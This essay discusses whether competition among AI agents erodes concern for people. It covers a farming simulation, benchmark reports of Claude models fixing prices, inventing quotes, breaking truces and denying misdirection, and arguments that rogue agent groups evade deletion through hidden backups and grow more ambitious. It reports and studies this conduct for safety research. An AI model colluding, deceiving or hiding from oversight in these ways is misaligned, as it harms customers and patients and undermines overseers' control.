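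Rewriting of the constitutions, rather than competition, probably caused some of the decline. A rewrite can fall on any of the ten places in a constitution, so the sharing rule has about a 2.5% chance of disappearing each round. If farms that lost the rule returned nothing, rewriting alone would cut the average return over 100 rounds to about 18%, not far above the altruists' 13.9%. The true effect may be smaller, because a model may still share without the rule or may write a new one. Chassang reports no run in which new farms went to survivors at random, so we can't tell how much selection added.

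### Why enforcement gave way

Chassang also analysed a simpler mathematical version of the game. Plain enforcement can disappear for the same reason as the hospital agents' habit of reporting. While every farm shares, a farm that stops checking its partners loses nothing. Selfish farms then find partners again. The norm enforcer's extra rule prevents this by making farms lose out if they stop checking. Chassang proves that a very large population of norm enforcers can drive out any rare mutant.

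It can't withstand a larger group of them. Let $s$ be the share of beer that enforcers give to people and $u$ the share of selfish farms. Enforcers trade only with enforcers, which leaves selfish farms to trade with one another. The enforcers grow faster only if

$$(1-s)(1-u)>u,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad u<\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

When enforcers give away half their beer, their share of the population shrinks once selfish farms exceed a third of it. In a small population with repeated mutations, selfish farms will eventually pass that threshold by chance, and enforcers are much less likely to regain the majority. In a population of ten farms, a single selfish farm has a 2.6% chance of taking over from nine enforcers, while a single enforcer has a 0.005% chance of taking over from nine selfish farms. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population will consist entirely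 of enforcers about 0.2% of the time.

The pragmatic norm enforcer is meant to avoid this trap. In the theory, it behaves like a selfish farm while its kind is in a minority, so it loses nothing by being rare. It refuses outsiders only once its kind makes up at least half of the population, and it starts sharing only when its kind is numerous enough to grow faster than selfish farms even after sharing. If it gives away up to half its beer, its kind must make up at least two thirds of the population before it starts sharing. Under the same assumptions about mutation, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms consists entirely of pragmatic ones at least half the time.

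The version in the simulation was more generous. It gave 30% even when its partner made no commitment to share. It also took into account the share of beer the whole population had returned in the last round. When that share was below 40%, it required only that a partner return something. People received 83% more beer than under simple altruism and 25% more than under norm enforcement, though the share still fell over time. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because this constitution also gave farms information that the others lacked.

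The same order appeared with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where the share returned ranged from 16.9% for altruists to 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, pragmatic enforcers again came first and altruists last, but norm enforcers did worse than plain enforcers under one method for choosing which principle to rewrite.

A hospital could use the pragmatic approach for some kinds of help. For example, its agents might spend ten minutes finding a patient a more convenient slot only while most of the other agents do the same. Applying this approach to consent would be dangerous, because agents would stop asking before they delete bookings just when others were already stopping. Consent needs a rule that holds no matter how many agents follow it, such as the database's block on unsigned deletions.

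### What the farming game leaves out

People in this economy can only drink the beer. Chassang assumes away all human control to find out whether agents can police one another, so nobody restores an old constitution, pauses the farms or changes what earns expansion. The steady decline is not a forecast for a hospital, which can do all three. The game is more relevant to a future in which agents allocate most resources and people control only the values the agents start with.

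The farms also get nothing in return for giving beer to people. Real customers can leave and real patients can complain, so real agents sometimes benefit from concern for people. However, the farms can see one another's actual commitments, so a selfish farm can't pretend to share. Real agents may lack this advantage. Chassang notes that even when a developer publishes a model's constitution, it is hard to verify that the model applies it to every important decision. He suggests judging partners by what they have done instead.

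Refusing to trade works as a punishment only while agents need partners. A farm that could grow both crops would lose nothing if every other farm rejected it. Chassang accepts that agents cannot discipline one another this way if production becomes concentrated.

The pace of the decline also means little outside the game. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting so the simulations would need less computation, so 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular number of months. The game copies whole agents, whereas in the Hugging Face incident, by Chassang's account, agents spread ideas through their message board. The model doesn't cover ideas that spread because they are persuasive, even if the agents that hold them gain no resources.

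### Competition between vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena tests how agents treat others when they compete for money. Andon Labs based it on a test in which one agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. That agent has to manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another.

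Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel there, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, it also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied having done so months later in simulated time, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short. Andon Labs found similar behaviour in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped the training on business and hostile agents that it blamed for this, as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* also notes. Anderson's statement that the behaviour then disappeared is slightly too strong, because Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it agreed to a price-fixing scheme and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. But Andon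 Labs found none of the other deception, such as lying about refunds, or grabs for power that it had seen in earlier models.

Opus 4.8's restraint may be fragile. When it declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed to fear being caught, whereas older Claude models more often cited ethics. It also often knew that it was in a simulation. Concern for customers that rests on fear of a penalty could disappear when the model doesn't expect one, so for the hospital it would be closer to successful enforcement than to care.

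The better behaviour came with worse results. Opus 4.8 lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In the single-agent test, it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 likewise describes the model as more honest than its predecessor when working as an agent, but somewhat easier to manipulate through hidden instructions. Anthropic says its other safeguards make up for this weakness in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training probably made the model less resistant to manipulation.

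Some of the loss that seems to come from honesty had another cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its working memory filled up and had to be condensed more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. An agent can also be honest without being gullible, just as a good purchasing manager can recognise a swindler and still deal honestly.

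Deception returned with the next models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was the only model to start price-fixing when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. This would support Anthropic's explanation if the company had restored the omitted training; otherwise, something else in the training can produce the same behaviour.

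Opus 5 followed in July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. In the Arena, however, it invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It refunded customers only $8.54 across six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. A good result on a general audit evidently doesn't guarantee decent behaviour when models compete for money.

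The Arena doesn't copy its winners, so it shows how agents behave under competition but not what selection would do to them over time. The results do suggest that a company choosing models by their earnings would have preferred the deceptive Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but also GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid refunds, to Opus 5, which mostly didn't. Competition therefore doesn't always favour the less considerate model, because differences in ability can easily outweigh the cost of treating customers fairly.

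### Do groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that selection can also act on the goals of whole groups. His argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could lead indirectly to an AI takeover. Because of how groups form, change and survive, he expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck when working alone and to seek help. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 900 agents have modest goals and 100 have ambitious ones. If 5% of the modest agents and 60% of the ambitious ones get stuck, 45 modest agents and 60 ambitious agents will look for partners. Ambitious agents would then be 10% of the population but 57% of those trying to form a group.

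Goals may also change within a group. An agent that happens to acquire a more ambitious goal has more reason to win others over to it, so that goal may spread further. Anderson calls this step more speculative. It is unclear whether ambitious goals are more persuasive or agents that hold them try harder to spread them.

Finally, if people delete rogue groups, the survivors will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden. Suppose 10 of 100 rogue groups at the hospital keep backups elsewhere, and each clean-up removes half of those groups and 90% of the others. Groups with backups then make up 36% of the survivors after one clean-up and 74% after two. The clean-ups are still useful, because only three or four groups remain after the second, but these will be harder to remove.

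Chassang draws a similar lesson from antibiotics, which can favour resistant bacteria when doses are too weak to kill susceptible ones. He recommends detecting misaligned agents early, tracing the files they wrote or read, and keeping other agents away from those files. He would also keep some capable models out of general use, so that the agents they may later have to monitor can't adapt to them in advance.

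Anderson himself calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed. Many agents looked for others after getting stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. The group also kept pursuing the modest goal of passing its tests. The return of the erased message board is also weak evidence of selection, since new agents probably reinvented it.

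The argument's step from persistence to ambition also needs more support. A group that only wants to preserve its notes could be extremely persistent. An ambitious group also need not be indifferent to people, since its ambition could be to cure a disease. The danger is a group that wants a great deal and treats people as obstacles. Anderson expects the pressures he describes to strengthen as agents become more capable, because fewer agents will get stuck on modest goals. This is plausible, but no experiment has measured it yet.

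### Who benefits when agents cooperate?

Concern for people might survive competition, because agents often learn to cooperate. Populations of agents have settled on shared conventions without a leader, and copies of Mythos 5 with conflicting tasks nearly always reached a truce. If cooperation helps agents succeed, selection could favour it, and agents might extend some of their regard for one another to people.

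Cooperation among agents can harm people. Members of a price cartel, for instance, have to communicate, keep promises and resist undercutting one another, and they profit by charging customers more. A 34% increase raises the price of a $2 drink to $2.68. Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm patients, by agreeing not to report one another.

The farming game gives another reason for doubt. At the end of the simulations, farms returned little beer to people but still refused a significant share of trades. Chassang suggests that the habit of refusing partners outlasted the sharing it was meant to protect. Agents might likewise keep strict rules about whom to work with after those rules have stopped helping anyone outside the group.

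Boyd and colleagues' result on punishment gives little reason to expect concern for people to survive competition among agents. The result depended on cooperative groups outcompeting others, but Chassang points out that giving to outsiders slows the whole group's growth, even if every member complies. Organic alignment has the same problem whenever people are outside the group whose success the agents share.

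Agents are more likely to cooperate with people who have something the agents need. If a request counts as complete only when the patient confirms the new appointment, an agent can't succeed by ignoring patients. Confused or unconscious patients lack this leverage, so someone else would have to hold it for them. People also need to know what agents are doing. Chassang proposes training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and explain it to people. That would help the hospital keep its leverage even when no single monitor can follow every exchange.

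### A test of the two expectations

An experiment could compare help for agents with help for people. Researchers would create 80 collectives of 100 agents each, with 90% of the agents willing to spend ten minutes helping either a colleague or a patient. In half of the collectives, the fastest agents would be the most likely to be copied. In the other half, the researchers would choose at random which agents to copy, to measure how much concern disappears through rewriting alone. Half of the collectives in each group would also give patients leverage by counting a request as complete only when the patient confirms it.

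Every ten rounds, the researchers would test a separate copy of each collective with staged requests for help. A colleague and a patient would ask for the same amount of time, and neither could offer anything in return. If helping reduces copying by 5%, as in the earlier calculation, willingness to help should fall to about 41% after 50 rounds where speed determines what gets copied. It should stay near 90% where copying is random and rewriting does little damage.

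If competition mainly removes concern for outsiders, help for patients should fall faster than help for colleagues where agents compete on speed and patients have no leverage. If cooperation naturally extends to people, the two kinds of help should last equally well even under those conditions. If help for patients survives only where patients have leverage, agents help them because they depend on them, and the hospital would have to make sure that its agents continue to need the patients' agreement.

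Researchers could use the same collectives to test the argument about ambition. They would let some agents recruit their own groups, assemble other groups at random, and record how much computing power and access each group requests. They would then repeatedly delete the groups they could find. If Anderson is right, the recruited groups should ask for more from the start, and the groups that survive each deletion should ask for more than the groups that were deleted.
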